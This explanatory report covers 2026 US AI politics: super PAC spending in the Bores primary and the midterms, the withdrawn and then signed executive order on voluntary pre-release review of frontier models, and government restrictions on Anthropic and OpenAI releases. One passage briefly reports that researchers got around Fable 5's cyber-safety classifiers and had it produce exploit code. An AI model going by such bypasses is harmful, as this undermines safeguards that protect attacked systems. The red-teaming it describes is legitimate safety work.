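Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Bores, used the China argument most directly. Its leaders called the RAISE Act an example of state laws that would "slow American progress and open the door for China", according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. But like SB 1047, the bill set no waiting period for model releases.

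The group launched in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a main committee with two affiliates, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republican ones. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can pay for issue advertisements without disclosing its donors. The whole network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while the main committee's filing showed $50.3 million.

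A few people supplied much of the money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Other backers included Conway, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation does not establish the position of OpenAI as a company, though voters and employees might understandably connect the two.

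Leading the Future says it supports regulation but wants Congress to lead. After the vote in Bores's race, it called for a national framework that would protect children, create jobs and ensure that "America wins the race against China". It had set out to oppose a "patchwork" of state laws, though Congress had passed no framework to replace them.

Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections. State legislators write the laws that Meta was trying to stop, and their campaigns cost less to support than those of members of Congress. In August 2025 Meta announced Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and a month later it announced a national committee, the American Technology Excellence Project. It justified them by warning that inconsistent state rules threatened American innovation and technological leadership. By early 2026 it planned to spend about $65 million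 on state races.

Public First, the main network on the other side, supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm. After Bores's primary, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

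Sources disagree about how much of that money reached election campaigns. The Associated Press described groups "partly funded by Anthropic" as spending on Bores's race, but Transformer has reported that recipients cannot use Anthropic's donations to influence elections. A donation can still help indirectly by paying for a group's other work, which frees up its unrestricted money. Anthropic had a commercial interest as well as a safety one, because it already published the kind of plan that state laws were making compulsory for its rivals.

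### The campaign against Bores

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. His main opponent was Micah Lasher, a former policy director for Hochul. Both Hochul and the retiring representative, Jerry Nadler, endorsed Lasher. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* gives these sums for the main outside spending and donations:

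| Source of money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Lasher | At least $10 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
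| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Employees of AI companies | Direct donations to Bores | More than $450,000 |

The AI groups supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. But with Bloomberg's money included, the two sides spent almost the same amount, with at least $18 million for Lasher or against Bores and about $19 million for Bores. Much of the money for Bores arrived late in the race.

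Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir and for taking donations from its employees. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, report that Bores said he had left Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement. The attack therefore targeted Democratic voters who disliked Trump's immigration policy, even though Lonsdale, Palantir's co-founder, was helping to fund it. The ads also criticized the support Bores received from rival super PACs. They did not use the argument about China that the group made against his bill.

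Bores campaigned openly on AI, calling for mandatory reporting, independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible "kill switch" for emergencies. In April he also proposed taxing AI use and shares in frontier companies and paying the proceeds to the public.

Lasher won with about 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 34%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is "the Fight of Our Time"*. The effect of the AI money is unclear. Bores's odds of winning on the prediction market Kalshi were 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and 31% the day before the vote. An independent poll in April showed him nine points behind. Every poll in May showed a gap of four points or less, and some had Bores ahead. The attacks may have hurt him but also brought him publicity, donors and sympathetic press coverage. Lasher had influential endorsements and would probably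 have been the favorite without any AI money.

Leading the Future didn't gain an obvious ally either. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centers, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". The campaign against Bores may have been intended mainly as a warning to other politicians. In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and Transformer described the attack on Bores as an attempt to use the same strategy.

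The warning had consequences for the people behind it. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In October, Conway's spokesperson announced that he would give the group no more money.

### The November results

Both networks claimed success in the November 2026 elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates had won, with two races still uncalled, and that 10 of Public First's 17 had won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. Winners supported by Public First included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

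Success rates of 85% for one network and 59% for the other are weak evidence of what their money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates had been certain to win and the other eight had each had an even chance, about 44 of the 48 would have won without any help. To measure the effect of the spending, researchers would need to compare these candidates with similar ones who received nothing.

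Leading the Future did less well in close races. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, had spent $4.8 million on her, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on Republicans in Montana and North Carolina who lost. Some candidates backed by Public First lost too, including several Republicans. Democrats did well across the country that year, which could explain many of these results without AI being a factor.

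An analysis by the Intercept, relayed by HR NEWS, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. This may have been sensible, because fewer people vote in primaries, many voters don't know the candidates, and party loyalty can't decide the result.

Voters had become wary of AI itself. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported another exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because that question covered both fears about powerful models and complaints about local construction and electricity bills, the result is weak evidence that voters want models reviewed before release. Brown, whom the cryptocurrency industry had targeted two years earlier,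 won a Senate seat in Ohio after campaigning on unease about data centers.

Money can influence legislators even if it changes few votes, because politicians may avoid a subject that might attract a hostile campaign. Bores warned that the spending against him would deter others from regulating AI. The visible cases are mixed. Leading the Future spent nearly $600,000 supporting Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, who stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" after the election. He may have already held that view, which would explain why the group chose him. In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but supported state AI rules.

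Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thought members of Congress would now fear voters more than AI money. Leading the Future may not need to influence many of them. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a group that wants to block a bill can succeed with 41 senators, while the bill's supporters also need the House and the president's signature.

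### Illinois and companies that want state laws

Illinois's SB 315, of July 2026, requires frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year, a requirement that legislators in California and New York had dropped. An annual audit need not delay any particular release, so it largely avoids the objection about lost time, but it does raise the objection about secrets. Under an early version of the RAISE Act, for example, auditors would have seen unredacted documents and assessed the developer's internal controls, and the developer would have published the auditors' report with sensitive passages removed.

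OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in March 2025, but has since reportedly been trying to get such laws passed. A company in its position has several reasons to want them. If the large states adopt nearly the same text, it can follow one set of rules everywhere without waiting for Congress, and Congress may later copy that text into a federal law. Helping to write a moderate bill also makes a stricter one less likely. Finally, a duty that binds every large developer solves the problem in the two-company game.

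A less public-spirited reason is that established companies can afford audits more easily. A $2 million audit would cost 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but only 0.01% for one earning $20 billion. Revenue thresholds like New York's weaken this advantage by exempting start-ups, but the largest companies still have it over smaller ones that the law covers.

Brockman's donations to a group that campaigned against a patchwork of state laws are consistent with OpenAI's reported effort if the company mainly wants uniform rules. But a company that wanted only uniformity would oppose any state that added a duty the others lacked, as Illinois did with audits. OpenAI supported California's register of AI auditors that September, which suggests it was willing to accept at least some outside checking.

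## The federal review order withdrawn on 21 May 2026

On 21 May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order that would have set up voluntary federal review of the most capable AI models before their release. The order was a response to Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed officials and bankers that spring. Trump said the order could cause the United States to lose its lead over China, but he signed almost the same text twelve days later.

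### Mythos and the comparison with drug approval

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of technology companies and banks, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the danger. But some cybersecurity experts told Reuters, in a report published in The Standard, that fears of unfettered hacking were overstated.

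The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out its use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Officials were already controlling access to Mythos informally. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, relayed reports that the White House had cited national security to stop Anthropic from offering the model to more companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but the government looked less closely at OpenAI's plans to widen access. Kahn called the treatment of Mythos "a kind of ad hoc licensing process", and it applied to one company's model without any published criteria.

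In early May, Fortune (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the White House was considering oversight of models before release. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, confirmed on Fox Business that officials were studying an executive order. He said models that might create vulnerabilities would go through a process and be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). He expected the process to apply first to Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*.

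Hassett's remarks, taken literally, described licensing. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

David Sacks objected too. He had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, summarized his position as a preference for hardening American systems over constraining American companies. But the government can do both. If attackers will have a model like Mythos in six months, hospitals and banks have six months to repair their software. They can repair more of it with early access to a capable model, which the draft order was meant to arrange.

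### What the draft offered and who wanted more or less

The draft did not follow Hassett's analogy. Most of it concerned the government's own defences, including faster security work on federal networks, more cyber hiring, and a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Only Section 3 dealt with the review of new models. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

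A developer that joined could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 90 days. It would also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would receive the model next. A developer that stayed out would face no penalty under the order. A clause stated that nothing in Section 3 authorized mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

Technology companies had given extensive comments over several weeks. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, reported that industry officials pressed the White House to cut the 90 days to 14. One of their sources said the officials also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The officials got much of what they wanted on who would lead, since the NSA had the final say over which models were covered.

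Cai and colleagues do not name the companies that asked for 14 days. A company that can decline a review has little reason to bargain over its length, so these companies either intended to take part or expected that refusing would be difficult. Critics call the second possibility de facto licensing.

At least two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, favored the voluntary system, according to Kahn. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, told reporters the week before the planned signing that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". Semafor also reported OpenAI's support and said the White House had given the company approval to seek state AI laws despite Trump's December order against them.

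OpenAI and Anthropic may have had less to lose by joining than other developers. Both were already holding back their strongest cyber models from the general public, so a government preview would have interfered little with their upcoming sales. A developer that planned to publish its next model immediately would have given up more, especially if the model was open-weight.

Some of Trump's supporters thought the draft was too weak. On 18 May more than 60 of them, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, sent him a letter organized by Humans First, a conservative group. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes their demand for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. They were asking for licensing, which even the officials who supported testing had backed away from. The signatories compared AI to nuclear systems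 and aviation, and wrote that America had not become great by letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public. Like Sacks, they appealed to national strength, but they thought it required control over the companies.

Some of the letter's support came from outside Trump's base. Its signatories included Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The institute campaigns on the risk that AI could destroy humanity and has pushed for regulation for years.

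It also sponsored a poll of Republican voters, published on 22 May, the day after the cancellation. Kahn reports that 79% favored government testing of AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted the government to be able to block the release of models that pose a national security threat. The second result, at least in Kahn's paraphrase, covers only models already assumed to be a threat. It is harder to settle who decides whether a model is a threat and how long they may take.

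A second poll gave a similar result for testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May, with a margin of error of 4 points. About 76% supported a plan, described as one Trump was considering, to let the government test advanced systems for national security risks before public release. Naming Trump probably raised that figure, and the question mentioned no delay or other drawback. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported from the same survey that 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing, and 12% wanted release without any testing.

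Americans for Responsible Innovation is also an advocacy group that wants more oversight of AI. Polls by campaigners are not neutral evidence, but these two would have to have greatly understated opposition to testing for the draft to have been unpopular with Republicans. The polls do not show how many of these voters would still support testing if they thought it would help China catch up.

### The calls and the cancellation

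Michael Kratsios, Sean Cairncross and Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, had briefed Sacks on the order earlier that week. Sacks told them he could live with it, though he pushed for a shorter window, according to a Washington Post report syndicated as *Silicon override* (2026). He began raising objections on Wednesday night, 20 May. On Thursday morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", a White House official told Cai and colleagues.

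The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin, when some executives were already traveling to Washington. Trump told reporters that he had disliked certain aspects of the order. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said. He did not specify which aspects.

Accounts differ on whether Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg helped to change his mind. Semafor reported that they and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the order. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied having influenced the decision. "I still don't know what was in that executive order", he wrote on X, adding that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only afterwards, as reported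 in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

The Washington Post's chronology partly supports the denials. Its article opens by saying that last-minute calls from the two executives helped stop the order, but later places those calls on Thursday afternoon. Trump had told reporters of his decision that morning. On this timeline, the calls could not have caused the cancellation, though they could have discouraged Trump from reversing it. One of the Post's sources said that, after the calls, Trump told his staff the order could not move forward.

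The evidence about Sacks is much stronger, because several officials described his intervention and nobody has reported a denial. However, those officials were not impartial, since Sacks had surprised people who had spent weeks on the order, and it suited them to blame an outsider. Semafor's sources said his push succeeded because it appealed to staff in the vice president's office and to officials at the National Economic Council, whose director, Hassett, had compared the plan to drug approval two weeks earlier.

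### Sacks's argument and the replies to it

Sacks made his case to Trump in private, so its content comes from officials and others who described it to reporters. Their accounts give four steps:

1. The leading developers already cooperate with the government.
2. A federal review before release would slow them down.
3. A voluntary review would become compulsory.
4. The lost time would help China win the AI race.

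The first step is largely true, since developers already gave models to CAISI. But the draft order would have added to that cooperation by bringing in security agencies. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified intelligence, or the knowledge of advanced hacking methods found in some of those agencies.

The first step also weakens the second. If companies were already submitting models and releasing them on schedule, a formal scheme would slow them only by asking for more time or more models than before. Sacks argued that the order would ask for more, and warned that it could delay even incremental updates. The officials who had drafted it answered that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait. The draft did set 90 days as a maximum, but it did not mention updates. The framework that agencies had yet to write would have determined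 whether a retrained version of a covered model needed a new review.

Sacks and other technology leaders gave two reasons to expect that a voluntary review would become compulsory. Companies might need approval in practice from the start, whatever the order said, and a later administration might abuse the system. Sacks pointed to Biden's stricter rules as a warning. White House officials replied that Trump's order would not bind a future president anyway.

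They are right that a future president could issue a stricter order whether or not Trump signed this one, but their reply omits that the job would be easier with a working test, trained staff and companies used to submitting their models. The clause against licensing would not prevent a stricter order, because it only barred officials from treating Section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme. A later president could rely on a different law, as Biden did with the Defense Production Act, but would need to find such a law or get one from Congress.

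Sacks gave figures for the fourth step on 8 June, a week after the signing. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said in an interview covered by Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. On those figures, a 90-day review could use up a third to a half of the lead, so Sacks had good reason to resist the longer window. But in the interview he was arguing against "an FDA for AI", which neither version of the order would have created.

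Officials who wanted the order also cited China, arguing that without a review, it could manipulate the new models to attack the United States. Sacks accepted part of this premise, since he described Mythos in the same interview as being at the level of a cyber weapon. The two sides disagreed about whether it was riskier to release an American model late or to release it before anyone had repaired the systems it could attack.

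Law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein replied in Lawfare to the argument five days after the cancellation. They considered the draft about as modest as federal intervention in frontier AI could be. They conceded that a voluntary programme could become the template for a mandatory one, but pointed out that the drafters had foreseen this objection and included a disclaimer. They thought the opponents really objected to the government having any settled role at all.

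They argued mainly that the government would stay involved in AI without the order. Cancelling it would leave in place what Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has called an "opaque and essentially lawless" alternative, in which officials get access to models through back channels and set the terms case by case. The treatment of Mythos fits that description well. Officials had restricted Anthropic's model and paid less attention to a similar one from its rival, and Anthropic had no written procedure to appeal to. A developer that fears arbitrary control therefore has a reason to want rules, if officials follow them.

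Frazier and Rozenshtein also predicted that a serious AI-enabled attack would one day force the White House to improvise under intense pressure, and that the result would be harsher than the draft. Frazier had an interest in the idea, having proposed a similar period for the government to "kick the tires" in an earlier article with Ball. Sacks feared that a mild scheme would lead to licensing, but Frazier and Rozenshtein thought licensing was more likely if no scheme existed when something went wrong. They concluded that only Congress could provide stability, because the president's policy depended on whom he had spoken to last.

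### The order Trump signed on 2 June

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within days. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not postpone a framework forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump decided enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window and approved the order that night. He signed it in private the next day.

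Anthropic welcomed the order as "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI". The company had just given another 150 organizations access to Mythos, although the White House had reportedly blocked an expansion a few weeks earlier.

The table compares the leaked draft, published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, with the text in the Federal Register.

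| Provision | Leaked draft, May 2026 | Executive Order 14409, signed 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a covered model | Up to 90 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners" |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits | Not authorized | Not authorized, in the same words |
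| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | Same |
| Who chooses the trusted partners | Developers and the government together | Same |
| Role of the Commerce Department | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Led by the Treasury | Same |
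| Prosecution of people who use AI for hacking | A priority for the attorney general | Same |

Only two of these provisions changed. The remaining edits were cosmetic, such as replacing "U.S. Government" with "Federal Government" in one clause.

Many news reports, including WIRED's and the Washington Post's, describe the window as the period before a model's public release. Both the draft and the signed order measure it back from the model's release to other trusted partners, which normally comes before the public release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, correctly says that the government gets access first, then the partners, then the general public.

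The difference could matter more than the cut from 90 days to 30. Suppose a developer gives the government the full 30 days, and its partners then need 60 days to repair their systems. The public would get the model 90 days after the government does, compared with 150 days under the draft's maximum. But neither version limited how long the partners could have the model to themselves. Selected partners had access to Mythos from April, and it was still not public when Trump signed.

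The 30-day window is a maximum, so a developer could offer five days and still comply with the text. The order also sets no starting point for the window if a developer skips the partner stage and releases directly to the public. A technology industry source had asked Axios whether companies could share a model with allied governments for safety testing during the 90 days. Neither version of the order resolved this, although an allied testing institute might count as a trusted partner.

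Reports about what Sacks won also mislead readers who don't compare the texts, because only the window changed after his call to Trump. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits him and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy at the National Economic Council, with pushing for the language against mandatory licensing. Its source added that Sacks had secured the shorter window, kept the framework voluntary and limited the order to advanced models. But the May draft already had a voluntary framework, covered only advanced models and contained the licensing clause word for word.

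Sacks may have obtained the other terms while officials were still writing the draft. He may also have had to defend them in the final negotiations, since Axios reports that some people wanted to make the framework mandatory. Either way, the terms did not result from the cancellation.

Sacks called the shorter review window a "game changer". He wrote in a post, reproduced in MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), that it would let American labs comply "without delaying new model releases". This is plausible if the government runs its tests during the developer's own testing and that testing lasts a month or more.

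Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance and now a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR, called the change a "minor win" for the industry in BGR (2026). He wrote that the government would still set the standard for covered models and help choose the partners, and that companies still had the same reasons to fear that a voluntary system would become mandatory. In his view, Sacks may have won on timing but lost overall, because "practically the same document was signed anyway".

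Both assessments can be right. Sixty fewer days is a large reduction in the delay for a developer that intends to take part. But if Sacks worried most that voluntary review would turn into licensing, the signed order should have troubled him almost as much as the draft, because it hardly changed that risk. His satisfaction with the signed order suggests that he cared more about the length of the delay, or that he had got as much as he could.

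Fear of falling behind China led to the postponement, which in turn delayed, at least briefly, talks that might have eased that fear. WIRED reports that Bessent wanted to explore a similar framework with China, but that those talks were on hold until the administration settled its own policy. If the talks succeeded, Chinese developers would face a comparable wait, and Sacks's fourth step would be much weaker.

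### Other explanations for the cancellation

One source told Axios that the order was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation", and that it was "just something doomers wanted". A dislike of regulation would help explain why a phone call from a former adviser outweighed weeks of work by his staff. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Trump had agreed to a signing ceremony for the first version and signed the second twelve days later.

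The Commerce Department, which wanted CAISI to keep its leading role, was also in dispute with the intelligence agencies over who would control the reviews, according to a Washington Post report cited by Kahn. Industry had doubts about the Treasury's role in the order, and one source asked Axios what expertise the department had in fixing software flaws. These disputes were probably not the main obstacle, because the final text did not settle them. It added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted but left the powers of the NSA and the Treasury unchanged.

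Senior officials disagreed about the substance as well. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* relays a Politico report that divided them into three camps. Sacks favored a light approach. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth led a group that wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because they feared foreign adversaries would use them as weapons. Wiles and Bessent wanted roughly what Trump eventually signed. The draft was a compromise between these camps, so few people in the White House may have been willing to defend it strongly when Sacks objected.

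A more mundane explanation is that chief executives could not attend the ceremony at short notice, which four people told Cai and colleagues was part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all planned to send lower-ranking executives. The prospect of an embarrassing photograph may have made it easier to cancel that day, but Trump could have rescheduled the ceremony and signed the same text. Instead, his staff changed the window, and he signed without a ceremony.

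Commercial motives are harder to separate from the argument about China. According to Reuters, industry advocates feared that the order would hurt profits if it slowed the release of new models or led companies to change how their models performed. That fear has nothing to do with China. Görgen observes that Musk's own laboratory stood to gain from the order's withdrawal, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. These motives are a reason to check claims about China by comparing the length of the review with the length of the American lead, though they do not make the claims false.

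The text of the order is better evidence of industry influence than any account of the phone calls. Before Sacks called Trump, companies had asked for 14 days instead of the draft's 90. The signed order set 30 days, and this was the only important change from the draft.

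## Federal control of releases after the June 2026 order

Within a month of signing Executive Order 14409, the Trump administration restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The order made review voluntary and stated that it did not authorize licensing, but officials did not rely on it for either restriction. They restricted Anthropic's models through export controls and OpenAI's through a request for which they cited no law. The voluntary framework the order called for came in August, after both companies' models were back on general sale, and the White House kept it secret.

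### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

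Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company would switch off both models for everyone. Anthropic later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

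Export controls usually restrict what companies send abroad, but they also cover "deemed exports", which happen when a foreign national gets access to controlled technology inside the country. A rule about exports could therefore close an American service to Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. In its statement, Anthropic said only that the government cited "national security authorities", without naming a statute.

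Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing of new models, his administration imposed export controls on one, Anthropic's Fable 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the controls as a licence requirement. The disclaimer did not prevent the controls, because the Commerce Department was acting under a different law and for a different purpose.

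The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the controls kept foreigners from getting help that a Chinese model already offered. But Anthropic was evaluating a criticism of its own product, and the government's letter gave no details to compare with Anthropic's results.

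Anthropic had already put Fable 5 through voluntary review. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would halt releases by every frontier developer. It did not object to the government having the power to block a dangerous model, but wanted that power to come from a statute, with a process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

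On 26 June the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, though it was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other partners. News reports put the length of the episode at two to three weeks. By Anthropic's dates, the controls lasted 18 days and Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19.

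Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. It promised the government broader early access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside evaluators, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). This standard is much vaguer than a test of what a model can do to a computer network, and another developer would struggle to know whether its own model met it.

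### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next release was GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the most capable of which was Sol. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked the company to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The Axios source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the release with Sam Altman on 24 June, wanting to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

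The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. In a memo quoted by Quartz (2026), Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public, saying it had told the government which partners were taking part. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer. In *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House approved customers.

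During the preview, CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company made "many changes" after talks with the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and close to the couple of weeks Altman had hoped for in his memo.

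A White House official disputed Axios's description of the administration as having given OpenAI a "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. That may be legally accurate, but OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, and Lutnick, whose department had imposed those controls, took a personal interest in the release. A company in that position could reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse, which would make the request de facto licensing.

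However, Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. The Information reported that Altman told staff a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. His remark could reflect either a desire for officials' goodwill for its own sake or a fear of what they would do without it.

OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". In a fuller quotation in Cybersecurity Dive, the company said the process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. This complaint concerns security rather than market share, because a defender who is not among the 20 partners has to wait while attackers look for other tools.

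| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of control | Export control directive | Request from two White House offices |
| Stated legal basis | National security powers over exports | None |
| When officials acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first, then some US organizations for Mythos 5 | About 20 partners |
| Period without general access | 12 June to 1 July for Fable 5 (19 days) | 26 June to 9 July (13 days) |
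| What the company did | New classifier and security commitments | Further testing and "many changes" |

### What the delays cost

Epoch AI estimates that the United States leads China by seven months. Fable 5's 19 days are about 9% of that lead, and GPT-5.6's 13 days are about 6%. Both periods are shorter than the 30 days of government access that Trump's order allows. OpenAI also previewed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the partners got it, so about six weeks passed between the first previews and the public release. The earlier month probably added little delay, because OpenAI spent multiple weeks testing and strengthening its safeguards before the launch.

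Anthropic's loss was greater than the number of days suggests, because its customers lost a model they had just started using, while OpenAI's only had to wait for a new one. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies that had built an export-controlled model into internal tools or autonomous agents might need to control who could access it, and that the same could apply to future frontier models. A foreign business that heard this advice would have a reason to prefer a model that the US government could not cut off. That reason supports the competitive-advantage claim better than the delay itself does, though it is hard to say how many customers acted on it.

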